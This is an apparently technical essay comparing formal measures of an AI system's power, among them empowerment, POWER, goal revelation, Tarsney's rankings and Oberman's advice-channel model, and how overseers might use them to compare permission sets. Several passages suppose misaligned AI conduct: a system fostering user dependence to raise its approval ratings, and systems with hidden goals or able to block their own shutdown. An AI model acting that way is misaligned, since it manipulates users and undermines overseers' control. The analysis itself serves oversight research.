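For a fully rational agent, empowerment is at most I, where I is the index log₂ Σ C(s, g), not mutual information. To see why, let Z be the sum, over all outcomes, of the highest probability that any action gives to that outcome. These highest probabilities are the agent's capabilities, so I = log₂ Z. Suppose the forecaster gives each outcome a probability proportional to its highest value. No action can then make an outcome more than Z times as likely as she forecast, so her loss is at most log₂ Z. The best forecast does at least as well, and its worst-case loss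 is the empowerment.

Under A, the index and empowerment are both 1 bit. Under B, the index is log₂ 2.8 = 1.485 bits and empowerment is 0.643 bits, so the inequality still holds. The observer also gained 1.485 bits when an action under B hit its target. In this symmetric case, the index measures only the information gained from a hit, while empowerment also accounts for the information lost through misses. The index therefore ranks B above A and empowerment ranks A above B, even though the index is always an upper limit on empowerment.

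For larger values of ζ, Heitzig and Potham show that the index is at least as large as a version of empowerment with an extra penalty for noise:

𝔈^ζ = max over p(x) of [I(X; W) − (ζ − 1) H(W | X)].

At ζ = 2, this gives B a score of 0.643 − 1.357 = −0.714 bits, compared with an index of 0.971. They conjecture that similar inequalities hold for sequences of decisions, but have not proved it.

The inequality can fail for agents that make mistakes, such as the person who is nine times as likely to choose the option she wants as any particular wrong one. With sixteen options, each leading to a different outcome, her empowerment is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. But she gets what she wants only 9/24 of the time, so her index at ζ = 1 is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

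### Goal revelation as a bridge

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues (November 2026) connect the two measures through a third quantity, goal revelation, which is the mutual information between an agent's goal and the history of states that results when it pursues that goal. It measures how much an observer who initially considers N goals equally likely could learn about which one the agent had. They define it for a person an AI system is helping, but an overseer can apply it to the system instead.

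They prove a chain of inequalities:

floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from actual behaviour ≤ empowerment.

Empowerment comes last because it is a maximum over all ways of acting, including the way the agent really acts. Goal revelation can't exceed the information that this behaviour carries, because the goal affects the world only through the agent's actions. The floor comes from attainment. If no history satisfies two goals, an observer can guess that the agent wanted whichever goal it attained. She is right with an average probability of at least c = 2^I/N, where I is again Heitzig and Potham's index. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain someone who guesses right that often can be. When c is at least 1/N, the floor is

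log₂ N − h(c) − (1 − c) log₂(N − 1),

where h(c) is the entropy of an event with probability c.

For the two permission sets, with the four outcomes as equally likely goals and ζ = 1, the values in bits are:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.208 | 0.643 |
| Goal revelation | 0.5 | 0.643 |
| Information from actual behaviour | 1 | 0.643 |
| Empowerment | 1 | 0.643 |

The chain holds in both columns, which is a useful check because Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that a language model carried out their derivations. Under B, each goal calls for a different action and all four quantities are equal. Under A, a system whose goal is w3 or w4 cannot achieve it, and the table is based on the assumption that it then chooses between its two actions at random, with equal probability. Half the information its actions carry is therefore about that random choice and not about the goal.

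Goal revelation ranks B above A here only because of that assumption. If the system always took action 1 when its goal was out of reach, goal revelation under A would be 0.811 bits and A would rank first. A measure of power shouldn't depend much on what an agent does when it can't reach its goal.

Goal revelation also doesn't measure whether the agent gets what it wants. In another example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has two possible goals and an interface that delivers the intended one with probability 0.9. If someone swaps the controls and she keeps using them as before, she never attains her goal. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer her goal from the result, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, while the floor falls from 0.531 bits to zero. For an AI system the loss might be temporary, since a system that noticed the swap could reverse its own choices. Empowerment,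 which also stays the same, would then be a better warning than the floor.

These are constructed cases, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, eight actions and five outcomes. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. The same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8 per cent of environments, and on both goal revelation and the floor in 41.8 per cent. The conditions favoured agreement, because every outcome was a possible goal and nobody had swapped any controls.

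The paper offers a second lower bound that an analyst can estimate from logs, even when goals overlap. It compares how often an agent satisfies the goal it is pursuing with how often a randomly chosen goal would be satisfied. Under B these rates are 0.7 and 0.25, and the bound is again 0.643 bits. But the analyst must know which goal the agent was pursuing each time, which is feasible for a person who states her request but much less so for an AI system that may have hidden goals.

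### Information and reward

Ji and colleagues ask whether an agent with high empowerment is also well placed to earn whatever reward it is later offered. They give each outcome an independent random reward from a normal distribution with mean zero, and calculate the average reward, J, that the agent earns by choosing its best skill. This resembles POWER with a different goal prior. For a finite number of states, they prove that

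J ≥ I/(c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8,

where I is the mutual information between skills and later states, in natural units (1 bit is 0.693 of them). Empowerment therefore guarantees some ability to earn rewards. But the guarantee is only a minimum, and it does not put situations in the right order. The two permission sets show this. For four outcomes, their standard prior gives each reward a variance of 4.

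| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment in bits | 1 | 0.643 |
| Guaranteed average reward | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Actual average reward | 1.13 | 1.24 |

A has the higher guarantee, but a system with B earns more, because expected reward is linear in the probabilities of the outcomes, while information depends on their logarithms. Raising the probability of a favourite outcome by 0.1 adds the same expected reward whether it starts at 0.7 or 0.9, but it adds about twice as much information at 0.9.

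Ji and colleagues make the point with a similar pair of cases. In the first, an agent can reach either of two targets with certainty. In the second, it can reach any one of three targets with probability 23/30. The first case has more empowerment, but they find that the second allows higher rewards. That finding depends on their rule that the variance of each reward equals the number of targets. If the variance is 1 in both cases, the two certain targets allow slightly higher rewards, 0.564 against 0.550. The comparison between A and B does not have this weakness, because both use the same four outcomes and rewards.

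An agent can have any amount of empowerment and gain nothing from it if rewards vary only in ways that its skills don't affect, as with the person who has seven working switches and four locked doors. In continuous spaces, empowerment may be of little use even when rewards do depend on the agent's choices. Ji and colleagues prove that an agent can have unlimited empowerment within a tiny region where every smooth reward is nearly constant. For example, a robot arm that can hold any of a million distinguishable positions within one millimetre has almost 20 bits of empowerment, but for most purposes those positions are all the same.

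## Whether one number can rank every situation

The measures differ even on which of the two permission sets gives the AI system more power. The table below lists their scores and those of another measure that Tarsney describes, which is the average, across the 16 events, of the highest probability the system can give each event.

| Measure | Score for A | Score for B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
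| Share of events the system can force | 0.75 | 0.0625 | A |
| POWER with uniform rewards | 0.667 | 0.680 | B |
| Index of individual power, ζ = 1 | 1 bit | 1.485 bits | B |
| Index of individual power, ζ = 2 | 1 bit | 0.971 bits | A |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0.643 bits | A |
| Average highest probability of an event | 0.75 | 0.7625 | B |

The three rows that favour A require certainty or give extra credit for reliability, while the three that favour B give 70% as much credit for a probability of 0.7 as for a certainty.

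The average over events is easy to calculate. Under A, the highest probability is 1 for the 12 events that contain w1 or w2, and 0 for the other four. Under B, it is 0.7 for an event with one outcome, 0.8 for two, 0.9 for three and 1 for all four. Tarsney suggests that this average at least roughly matches the intuitive notion of power.

The average contains a goal prior, though it seems to avoid one. It gives equal weight to each of the 16 events an agent might want to bring about. This makes it the same as POWER when a separate fair coin flip sets each outcome's reward to 1 or 0. Choosing the average over POWER with uniform rewards therefore only changes the prior.

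### Four rankings that need no weights

Tarsney looks for rankings that don't use such weights. He compares the sets of lotteries directly and gives four definitions of when one range of lotteries is "wider" than another.

To test them, he imagines a random agent, which maximises expected utility but whose utilities are drawn from a probability distribution. The distribution has to reflect ignorance about the agent's goals, so he sets three conditions. It must favour no outcome over another, it must leave every assignment of utilities possible, and it must give zero probability to an agent that values all outcomes equally. Many distributions meet these conditions, and a ranking passes only if its prediction about the agent's choice holds for all of them.

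| Relation | When situation 1 ranks above situation 2 | What a random agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Situation 1 offers every lottery that situation 2 offers, and more | 1 more often than 2 |
| Interiority | All the lotteries in situation 2 lie inside the set for situation 1, away from its edge | 1 with probability 1 |
| Relabelled inclusion | Inclusion holds after swapping the labels of outcomes | 1 at least as often as 2 |
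| Relabelled interiority | Interiority holds after swapping the labels of outcomes | 1 more often than 2 |

Adding an action that produces w3 for certain to permission set A increases the system's power by inclusion. Letting a system read a code before it types one also increases its power by inclusion, since it can ignore what it has read. Tarsney notes that free information never removes a lottery from the set available to the system.

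Interiority requires an improvement in every direction. Suppose each action under B produces its target outcome with probability 0.8 instead of 0.7, and the remaining probability is still split equally among the other outcomes. The old lotteries all gave each outcome a probability of at least 0.1. The new set includes every lottery that gives each outcome at least 0.067, so the old set lies entirely inside it. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others would do better with the new actions.

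Relabelling allows comparisons between agents that control different things. A system that can make either w3 or w4 certain has exactly as much power as one with set A, because swapping labels turns one set into the other.

Relabelled inclusion gives a weaker guarantee than ordinary inclusion, because an extra lottery may help only agents that would have chosen that situation anyway. In Tarsney's example, situation 1 offers the lotteries (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), while situation 2 offers only (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the lottery in situation 2 into the first lottery in situation 1, so situation 1 ranks higher. But an agent chooses situation 2 if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and situation 1 if it prefers the second to the first. These preferences are equally likely, so agents are no more likely to choose the higher-ranked situation.

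None of the four relations ranks A against B. Every lottery under A gives at least two outcomes a probability of zero, and every lottery under B gives all four outcomes at least 0.1, so the two sets have no lottery in common and neither includes the other. This remains true after relabelling, which changes which outcomes have zero probability under A but not how many do. Neither set can therefore lie inside the other, with or without relabelling.

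Turner and colleagues also use relabelling, but of the prior instead of the lotteries. They caution that their comparisons hold for only one pair of situations at a time. Most relabelled versions of a prior may rank situation 1 below situation 2, and most may rank 2 below 3, without most of them ranking all three in that order.

### Why no complete ranking passes the test

Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that a complete ranking, one that compares every pair of situations, cannot pass his test. One pair of situations with four possible outcomes is enough to prove this. In the first, an agent can eliminate one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each.

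One kind of agent assigns a utility of 0 to a single outcome it dislikes and 1 to every other outcome. Another kind assigns 1 to a single outcome it likes and 0 to the rest.

| Agent | Expected utility from eliminating | Expected utility from boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes one outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The proof then takes four steps.

1. Draw an agent of the first kind, with each outcome equally likely to be the one it dislikes. The draw favours no outcome, and the agent always chooses to eliminate.
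2. Draw an agent of the second kind in the same way. It always chooses to boost.
3. These draws break one of Tarsney's conditions, because they leave most assignments of utilities impossible. To fix this, keep each pattern with probability 0.99 but let every utility vary by up to 1/12, and otherwise draw all four utilities at random between 0 and 1. Changes of less than 1/12 cannot close a gap of 1/6 between two expected utilities, so the agent still chooses as before at least 99 per cent of the time.
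4. A complete ranking has to place one situation at least as high as the other. If it places eliminating at least as high, the second draw contradicts it. If it places boosting at least as high, the first draw does.

A tie has the same problem, because it implies that a random agent is equally likely to choose either situation. The average over events gives both situations 0.646, and POWER with uniform rewards gives both 0.6. But almost every agent from the first draw chooses to eliminate, and almost every agent from the second chooses to boost. Among measures that don't tie, empowerment is higher for eliminating (0.415 bits against 0.208), while the index at ζ = 1 is higher for boosting (1 bit against 0.415).

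Tarsney explains the result by distinguishing agents that are easy to please, which mainly want protection from a few bad outcomes, from agents that are hard to please, which want to make a few good outcomes more likely. The ability to prevent bad outcomes and the ability to make good ones more likely are different sorts of power, and we don't know how to weigh one against the other if we know nothing about the agent's goals.

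### The same agents with permission sets A and B

An agent that dislikes one outcome can avoid it for certain under A, but only with probability 0.9 under B. An agent that likes one outcome gets it with probability 0.5 on average under A and 0.7 under B. A therefore gives more power to agents that are easy to please, and B to agents that are hard to please.

But these are averages, and Tarsney's test compares how likely an agent is to choose each situation. Among agents that like one outcome, those that want w1 or w2 choose A, and those that want w3 or w4 choose B. The choices split evenly, although B has the higher average. No draw that meets Tarsney's conditions makes a random agent more likely to choose B than A, because half the time one of the agent's favourite outcomes is w1 or w2, and A then delivers it for certain.

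With independent uniform utilities, about 61 per cent of agents would choose A. POWER is still higher for B because the minority that prefers B gains more from it than the majority gains from A. Turner and colleagues describe a similar divergence in their theory and compare it to the difference between a median and a mean.

An overseer should therefore decide whether she wants to predict the system's choices or measure what it could achieve. If the system could choose its own permissions, she might expect it to pick A. But if she measures how well an unknown agent could do on average, assuming uniform utilities, B gives it slightly more power.

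### What the theorem leaves open

Proposition 5 shows that no complete ranking can always predict a random agent's more likely choice without information about where the agent's goals come from. It doesn't rule out complete rankings interpreted in other ways. For example, the average over events is still correct as an average. The proposition also doesn't apply to an analyst who uses some knowledge of how training produces goals to choose a prior.

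Every prior that treats outcomes alike also gives the same ranking for some pairs of situations that the four relations leave unranked. Heitzig and Potham defend their preference for reliability with such a pair, holding that a person has more power when she can choose between two certain outcomes than between two coin tosses. Suppose the certain outcomes are w1 and w2, one toss gives w1 or w2, and the other gives w3 or w4. None of the four relations ranks these situations, but the choice between certain outcomes has at least as much POWER under every prior that treats outcomes alike.

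The benefit of choosing between two options depends on how much their values differ. If R₁ to R₄ are the rewards of the four outcomes, the average benefit is E|R₁ − R₂|/2 for the certain outcomes and E|R₁ + R₂ − R₃ − R₄|/4 for the coins. The second is never larger than the first, because good and bad rewards partly cancel within each coin toss. The example therefore supports the axiom only weakly. People can agree that the certain outcomes give more power and still disagree about A and B, where the preference for reliability changes the order.

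Tarsney sees another exception in agents with nearly absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, and it includes every other set of lotteries. Suppose a system falls just short of this, with four actions that each bring about a different outcome with probability 0.99. None of the relations ranks this system above one with set A, because the nearly absolute system can't rule out any outcome. But an agent with utilities between 0 and 1 would lose at most 0.01 in expected utility by having these four actions instead of A, and an agent that wanted only w3 would gain 0.99.

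Tarsney also says that the probability of choosing one situation over another varies smoothly with the available lotteries, but this is not true when agents are indifferent. A random agent choosing between absolute power and A picks absolute power three-quarters of the time, because half of all agents are indifferent and decide by chance. If the actions succeed with a probability just below 1, those indifferent agents all choose A, and the share that picks the nearly absolute power falls to half or less. His conclusion still holds because those agents have very little utility at stake. An incomplete ranking is therefore a more serious limitation when comparing ordinary permission sets than when warning against nearly unlimited ones.

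### Four requirements for a measure of power

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, begins with the requirements that a measure should meet. He studies an AI system that can only give advice, and asks how much power a person loses by relying on it. He sets four requirements:

1. Prior-free: the measure does not depend on a probability distribution over reward functions.
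2. Steering, not luck: it tracks the ability to make outcomes different, not how good the available outcomes already are.
3. Calibrated: the AI system's power is zero when its messages have no effect, and equals that of an agent acting directly when the person follows every message.
4. Loss-compatible: subtracting one value from another gives a single figure for how much less a person can now attain.

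POWER fails the first two requirements. Empowerment meets those but fails the fourth, because a loss measured in bits doesn't show what a person can still achieve by her own standards. Because of this weakness, an assistant locked four useful doors to keep seven useless switches working.

Oberman also assesses a dominance order, which ranks one situation at least as high as another if an agent could do at least as well in it, whatever the agent's utility function. For a single choice, this is Tarsney's inclusion. For a sequence of choices, the order compares the ways an agent could divide its time among states and actions, with later time counting for less. Oberman finds that the order meets every requirement it can express, but it leaves many pairs unranked, so it can't express a loss as a single number.

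He therefore proposes applying the dominance order first, then breaking ties with a score that adds further information, such as a prior or a utility function. Scores that respect the order can disagree only about pairs that it leaves unranked. This describes the disagreement about A and B well, but not every measure respects the order. The index in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* can fall when someone who makes mistakes gains more options.

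### Whether POWER counts luck as control

Oberman supports the second failure with the example of a state "showered with reward regardless of action", which has high POWER although the agent controls nothing. Turner and colleagues' example of a dead-end state partly supports him, because its POWER can be 1/2 or even the maximum.

How serious this is depends on the prior. Suppose the prior treats all outcomes alike, with an average reward of m. A system that has no choice then scores m whatever lottery it faces, so it can't score higher by being in a fortunate place. Subtracting m from every score leaves the average benefit of being able to choose:

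E[max over actions a of Σ P(w | a) R(w)] − m.

With uniform rewards, this is 0.167 for A and 0.180 for B. Systems with no choice now score zero, and B still ranks above A.

When a coin decides each reward, the remainder is half the average gap between the highest and lowest probabilities that the system can give an event. This is because the highest probability it can give an event and the highest it can give the event's complement add up to 1 plus the gap for that event. The highest probability, averaged over all events, is therefore 1/2 plus half the average gap, and subtracting 1/2 leaves the remainder. The average gap is 0.5 for A and 0.525 for B, and it measures only how far the system can move probabilities.

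If the prior treats outcomes differently, Oberman's objection is correct. Suppose w1 always has a reward of 1, while the other three rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. A system that can only produce w1 scores 1, but a system that can choose freely among w2, w3 and w4 scores 3/4. Subtracting what each system would get by choosing an action at random gives 0 and 1/4, which puts the two systems in the right order. This correction requires a baseline for how the system would act without using its power.

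An analyst can therefore correct for luck, but the ranking still depends on the choice of prior. Subtracting m lowers both scores by the same amount, so B still ranks first when rewards are rare, and A still ranks first when almost every outcome is rewarded.

### Measuring what advice takes away

Oberman measures a person's power by what she can guarantee, whatever the AI system says. Let ε be the fraction of her behaviour that follows its advice. For a utility function u and a state x, her guaranteed value is

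W_u(x, ε) = max over π of min over σ of V_u(x, ε, π, σ).

Here π is how she acts when she is not following advice, σ is how the AI system chooses its messages, and V_u is the resulting discounted total utility. Her power is the collection of these values, one for every utility function she might have.

Suppose a person chooses each day between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. On her own, she always chooses the hard task. If she follows advice a fraction ε of the time, a hostile adviser could make her choose the easy task that often, so she can guarantee only an average of 1 − ε a day. A kind adviser that always recommends the hard task leaves her no worse off in practice, but her guarantee is still 1 − ε because she could not prevent the loss if the adviser became hostile.

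Oberman proves that greater reliance never raises any of the guaranteed values, provided that the AI system can recommend anything the person could do herself. On the extra occasions when she follows its advice, the system can recommend what she was going to do anyway, so it can do at least as much damage as a system she relies on less. The result holds for every utility function, so it needs only the dominance order and no weights. It covers a person whose own plans don't use what the advice says. It remains open whether the result also holds for someone who learns from the advice and then makes her own plan.

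Reliance can also grow. In Oberman's model, a message m changes it according to

ε_{t+1} = (1 − δ)ε_t + η(m)(1 − ε_t),

where δ is the rate at which reliance fades and η(m) is how strongly the message builds it. The AI system earns approval for each message, plus a bonus that grows with ε because a reliant user gives higher ratings. It can give the most helpful answer, or it can give a slightly less helpful one that encourages dependence.

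In one example, encouraging dependence lowers immediate approval by 0.1 and raises approval in each later round by at most 0.01, with a discount factor of 0.95 and no fading of the effect. If the AI system does this in the first round of a 15-round session, the discounted later gain is about 0.097, which is less than the initial loss. In a 16-round session, the gain is about 0.102. Adding one round therefore changes the system's best policy from never encouraging dependence to encouraging it. If the sessions never reset, the system would keep encouraging dependence for 64 rounds, until the person followed its advice about 47 per cent of the time.

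This leads to Oberman's main result about safeguards. Checking at deployment that the person currently ignores the advice doesn't limit what she may lose later, because the system's messages change how much she relies on it. An external cap on reliance limits how much of her guarantee she can lose, and resetting the relationship often enough removes the incentive to build dependence. Neither safeguard undoes changes the advice has already made to her situation. These results come from a simple model that represents all of a person's trust by one number.

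Oberman's single figure for a person's loss does not fully meet his own second requirement. In one of his examples, a person has only one action, "carry on". She begins in a good state, but the advice affects how she carries on, and she eventually becomes stuck in a bad state. The figure rises to its maximum, although she never had a choice to lose. It is a reasonable measure of the harm the adviser caused, but she lost good fortune, not the ability to steer.

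He measures the AI system's power separately, as the largest change it can make to the probability of any event compared with what would happen without it. This measure needs no prior, but it needs a default course of events, and the choice of default can determine whether A or B ranks higher. If the four outcomes would otherwise be equally likely, the system can change an event's probability by up to 0.75 under A and 0.45 under B. If w1 and w2 would otherwise each have a probability of one half, the figures are 0.5 under A and 0.8 under B. An overseer can often observe how a service runs without the AI system, so she may find a default easier to justify than a prior.

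### Choosing a comparison for the decision

A partial order is enough when an overseer is deciding whether to remove a permission while keeping everything else the same. When the order does not rank two situations, as with A and B, she knows that their ranking depends on which goals she considers.

If she has to choose between such sets, she needs a score with declared weights. Suppose she considers only agents that like one outcome, with total weight λ, and agents that dislike one outcome, with weight 1 − λ. The scores are then

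A: 0.5λ + (1 − λ), and B: 0.7λ + 0.9(1 − λ).

The two scores are equal when λ is 1/3, so she can report that B gives the system more power if agents of the first kind have more than a third of the weight. Someone who disagrees with her weights can then see whether using their own would change the ranking. Fixed weights also let her compare the same system from month to month.

A set of scores is more useful than a single number when people can't agree on weights or when different harms call for different limits. The following table shows an agent's average probability of getting an outcome it likes, by how many of the four outcomes it likes.

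| Number of outcomes the agent likes | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Two | 0.833 | 0.8 |
| Three | 1 | 0.9 |

The average over events weights these rows by 4, 6 and 4, the numbers of events that contain one, two and three outcomes. B's average is slightly higher, at 0.7625 against 0.75, although A scores higher in two of the three rows. An overseer who mainly fears that the system will bring about one particular disaster would look at the first row and choose A. If she is more worried that it could reliably block any one outcome, such as its own shutdown, she would look at the last row and choose B.

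## How outcomes are divided and weighted

After choosing the weights, an analyst still has to decide which end states to treat as different outcomes. This decision can change the scores of permission sets A and B without any change in what the system can do.

Suppose w1 means that the system saves a backup, w2 that it installs an upgrade, and w4, as before, that the company loses all its data. The analyst then splits w1 into three outcomes because the backup's filename can end in a, b or c, although nobody cares which letter it is.

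### Splitting one outcome into three

If the system can choose the letter, permission set A lets it bring about any of four outcomes for certain, instead of the two in the old list. The system's empowerment rises from 1 bit to log₂ 4 = 2 bits, because an observer who sees the outcome can now tell which of four things the system did. POWER with uniform rewards rises from 2/3 to 4/5, because the system takes the best of four random rewards instead of two.

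If the software picks the letter at random, empowerment stays at 1 bit. Any of the three filenames tells the observer that the system chose to make a backup, and the letter tells her nothing more about its choice. POWER falls, however. Each filename has its own independent reward, so making a backup is worth the mean of the three, M, and the system compares M with the reward for the upgrade. When M = m, the larger of the two averages (1 + m²)/2, so

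POWER = (1 + E[M²])/2 = (1 + 10/36)/2 ≈ 0.639.

For a single uniform reward, the average of the square is 1/3, which gives the original 2/3. The mean of three rewards varies less than one reward, so the two options tend to be closer in value and the system gains less by choosing between them. The number of outcomes the system can reach still rises from two to four, although it can't guarantee any particular filename.

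Splitting an outcome into versions can also reverse the ranking of A and B. In the two middle rows of this table, the system chooses a version in advance and gets that version whenever the outcome occurs, even by accident.

| Outcomes on the list | Empowerment, A | Empowerment, B | POWER, A | POWER, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original four | 1 | 0.643 | 0.667 | 0.680 |
| w1 in three versions, system chooses | 2 | 1.228 | 0.800 | 0.739 |
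| w3 in three versions, system chooses | 1 | 1.228 | 0.667 | 0.739 |
| w1 in three versions, chance picks | 1 | 0.643 | 0.639 | 0.666 |

Splitting w1 puts A ahead on POWER, while splitting w3, which a system with A can't reach, puts B ahead on empowerment. (Under B the system can make all six outcomes equally likely, which gives log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, of which 1.357 bits remain once the action is known.) An analyst could therefore get the answer they wanted by describing one outcome in more detail than the others.

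Merging outcomes causes the opposite error. If the analyst records only whether the data survive, the backup and the upgrade count as the same outcome, and A gives the system no empowerment. But if one permission set contains every action in the other, it scores at least as high however the analyst divides the outcomes, assuming the system chooses well.

### Why three axioms lead to a bare count

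Economists ran into this problem when they tried to measure freedom of choice. They compare option sets, which are lists of things that a person can have simply by choosing them. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for ranking such sets:

- No choice: all sets with a single option offer the same freedom.
- Monotonicity: two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
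- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare.

If the ranking is also transitive, these axioms force it to rank sets only by how many options they contain. By the no-choice axiom, {x} ties with {z}, so adding y to both means that {x, y} ties with {z, y}. Likewise, {y} ties with {v}, so adding z to both means that {y, z} ties with {v, z}. By transitivity, {x, y} then ties with {v, z}, even though the two sets share no options. Repeating these steps shows that all sets of equal size tie. For sets of different sizes, {x, y} beats {x} by monotonicity, so adding z to both means that {x, y, z} beats {x, z}.

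Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the result a "naive principle". They illustrated the problem with the independence axiom by adding a red car to a set that already includes a blue one, an example that Basteck and Lojkine cite. A person who can only take the train and a person who can only take a blue car have equal freedom by the no-choice axiom. If both may also take a red car, the independence axiom implies that they are still equally free, though the first can choose between rail and road and the second can choose only the car's colour.

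The theorem covers only options with certain outcomes, so it applies to A but not to B. It also explains why measures built on such different ideas agree when outcomes are certain. When a system can secure any one of k outcomes, its empowerment and its POWER with uniform rewards both depend only on k and rise with it. Both measures therefore rank such systems by the number of outcomes they can secure, which depends on the analyst's list of outcomes.

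Dividing by the length of the list doesn't solve this. The philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed measuring a person's freedom by the share of listed actions they are free to take. Under a similar index for outcomes, a system with A would score two out of four. If the analyst split w3, which the system can't bring about, into three versions, the score would drop to two out of six.

### Options that nobody could value

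Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, objected to the no-choice axiom. He imagined two situations in which he wants to walk home. In the first he may only hop on one leg, and in the second he may only walk. Sen thought it absurd to say that he has as much effective freedom in the first as in the second. A similar objection applies to monotonicity, since permission to hop adds little for someone already free to walk.

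Sen concluded that effective freedom depends on preferences, which raises the question of whose preferences to use. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster 2010) distinguishes rankings that use no preferences, a single preference and several. Using no preferences leads to the bare count. If we use only the person's actual preference, a set is only as good as its best option. An AI system that wanted w1 would then lose no power when the overseer took away its ability to produce w2. The overseer also couldn't use this ranking, because she doesn't know what the system wants.

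In 1982, Peter Jones and Robert Sugden suggested judging a set of options by the several preferences that a reasonable person might have in the agent's position, whether or not the agent has them. On their account, adding an option leaves freedom unchanged unless the option is significant, meaning that at least one reasonable person would strictly prefer it to everything else in the set. Adding a significant option increases freedom.

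Jones and Sugden proved that the rule that significant additions increase freedom and other additions leave it unchanged conflicts with the no-choice axiom whenever all reasonable people prefer one option to another. Suppose they all prefer walking to hopping. Adding walking to {hop} is significant, so {walk, hop} offers more freedom than {hop}. Adding hopping to {walk} is not significant, so {walk, hop} offers the same freedom as {walk}. Therefore {walk} offers more freedom than {hop}, but under the no-choice axiom, they offer the same freedom.

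Giving up the no-choice axiom may be acceptable in a theory of freedom, but it is awkward in a measure of power. A system with only one possible action would score higher if reasonable people liked the result, so the measure would again count luck as power. The alternative is to keep the axiom and count only the options in a set that are best by some reasonable preference. Pattanaik and Xu's later work includes a count of this kind. But under this count, a person who can only hop gains nothing when he is also allowed to walk, because each set contains one option worth counting. The filenames also remain a problem, because someone who wants a backup is indifferent between the letters, so all three versions tie for best and are all counted.

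The reasonable-preference test has a worse fault when we apply it to an AI system. No reasonable company wants to lose all its data, so the test would exclude w4 and ignore the system's ability to cause that loss. An overseer who worries about strange goals has to include preferences that no sensible person holds. But if she includes every possible ranking of the outcomes, each option is best under some ranking, so she has to count every option again.

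### Weighting options by how different they are

Another solution is to consider how similar the options are instead of how good they are. Basteck and Lojkine note that Pattanaik and Xu did this in 2000, using a notion of similarity that doesn't depend on the agent's preferences. Having both the red and blue cars would then count for little more than having one, and the same would be true of the three filenames.

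Similarity is a matter of degree, so the analyst has to decide where to divide outcomes into groups. Suppose the system can set the length of an outage to any whole number of minutes from 0 to 59. Each length is similar to the next, but the shortest and longest are very different, so there is no natural place to divide them. If outages in the same group must differ by less than 10 minutes, the analyst needs six groups, and the system's choice among them is worth 2.58 bits. If she allows differences of less than 20 minutes, she needs three groups, and the choice is worth 1.58 bits.

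The analyst has to decide how to measure similarity between outcomes. Moving the decimal point in a payment changes hardly any data, while reformatting a log file may change thousands of characters. Counting changed characters doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, but it treats the ability to reformat the log as the greater power. If the analyst gives the payment more weight because a customer could lose their savings, the measure depends on the customer's preferences.

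### Whose preferences decide

Basteck and Lojkine derive similarity directly from preferences, treating two outcomes as the same for an agent if she would be indifferent between them under every preference she might have. For example, when a rule assigns objects to people who care only about their own object, two assignments count as the same for anyone who gets the same object in both.

Applying this test to the AI system's own possible preferences doesn't help if the system could have any goal. Its goal could be for the filename to end in b, perhaps because another program reads that letter as a signal. Then no two outcomes are equivalent, and the analyst has to count every distinction she can describe.

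The overseer could instead use her own preferences. This works when she is responsible for one asset and nobody else has a stake in it. When others do have a stake, the measure could miss power that affects them. For example, a system that could publish customers' messages would count as having no power in that respect if she didn't mind their being published.

For most purposes, she should use the preferences of everyone the system can affect. She would list two outcomes separately if any of those people could care which one occurs. The three filenames then count as one outcome, and the empowerment of a system with A returns to 1 bit. This brings preferences back into the measure, but they aren't the system's, so the score stays the same when the system's goals change.

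People may not care now about something that gives the system more power later. For example, nobody minds an unused password in a file, but a system that has one can do more next week. The overseer should therefore apply the test to final outcomes and look far enough ahead for the password to make a difference to someone.

Counting only the outcomes that matter to others gives a different measure of power from counting every outcome a system can produce. If a system can choose among 50 log formats and can also switch a customer's service on or off, it can produce 100 combinations, but the customer notices only whether the service is on. An overseer estimating the system's power over the customer should therefore count two outcomes.

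Power over a group isn't the sum of the power over its members. In Basteck and Lojkine's example of three people choosing in turn among objects a, b and c, the first person can decide which of two objects the second gets and which of two the third gets. But she can give the pair only three combinations: b and c, a and c, or a and b.

Basteck and Lojkine also compare an agent's power over others with her influence on her own results. If she can't change anyone else's result without changing her own, she can't produce more combinations of results for the others than she has possible results for herself. This limits a person choosing an object, but it needn't limit an AI system that manages other people's accounts, since the system's own result may be the same whatever it does with the accounts.

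Limiting people's power over one another can conflict with giving them freedom. Basteck and Lojkine consider rules that assign one object to each person, are efficient and can't be manipulated by any group. Some of these rules let every person choose freely among all the objects for at least some preferences of the other people. Others never let anyone choose among more than two objects for another person. With four or more people, no such rule does both.

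### Where the AI measures make this choice

With POWER, the analyst makes this choice by choosing a distribution of reward functions. Giving the three filenames independent rewards assumes that a system could care as much about the letter as about whether to make a backup. If the three always have the same reward, POWER under A stays at 2/3, whether the system or chance picks the letter. The analyst can also choose a distribution in between. If the system picks the letter, and the filenames share one reward with probability 0.9 and have independent rewards otherwise, POWER is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 4/5 = 0.68. Correlated rewards thus serve as a similarity weighting, and the analyst has to justify the correlations.

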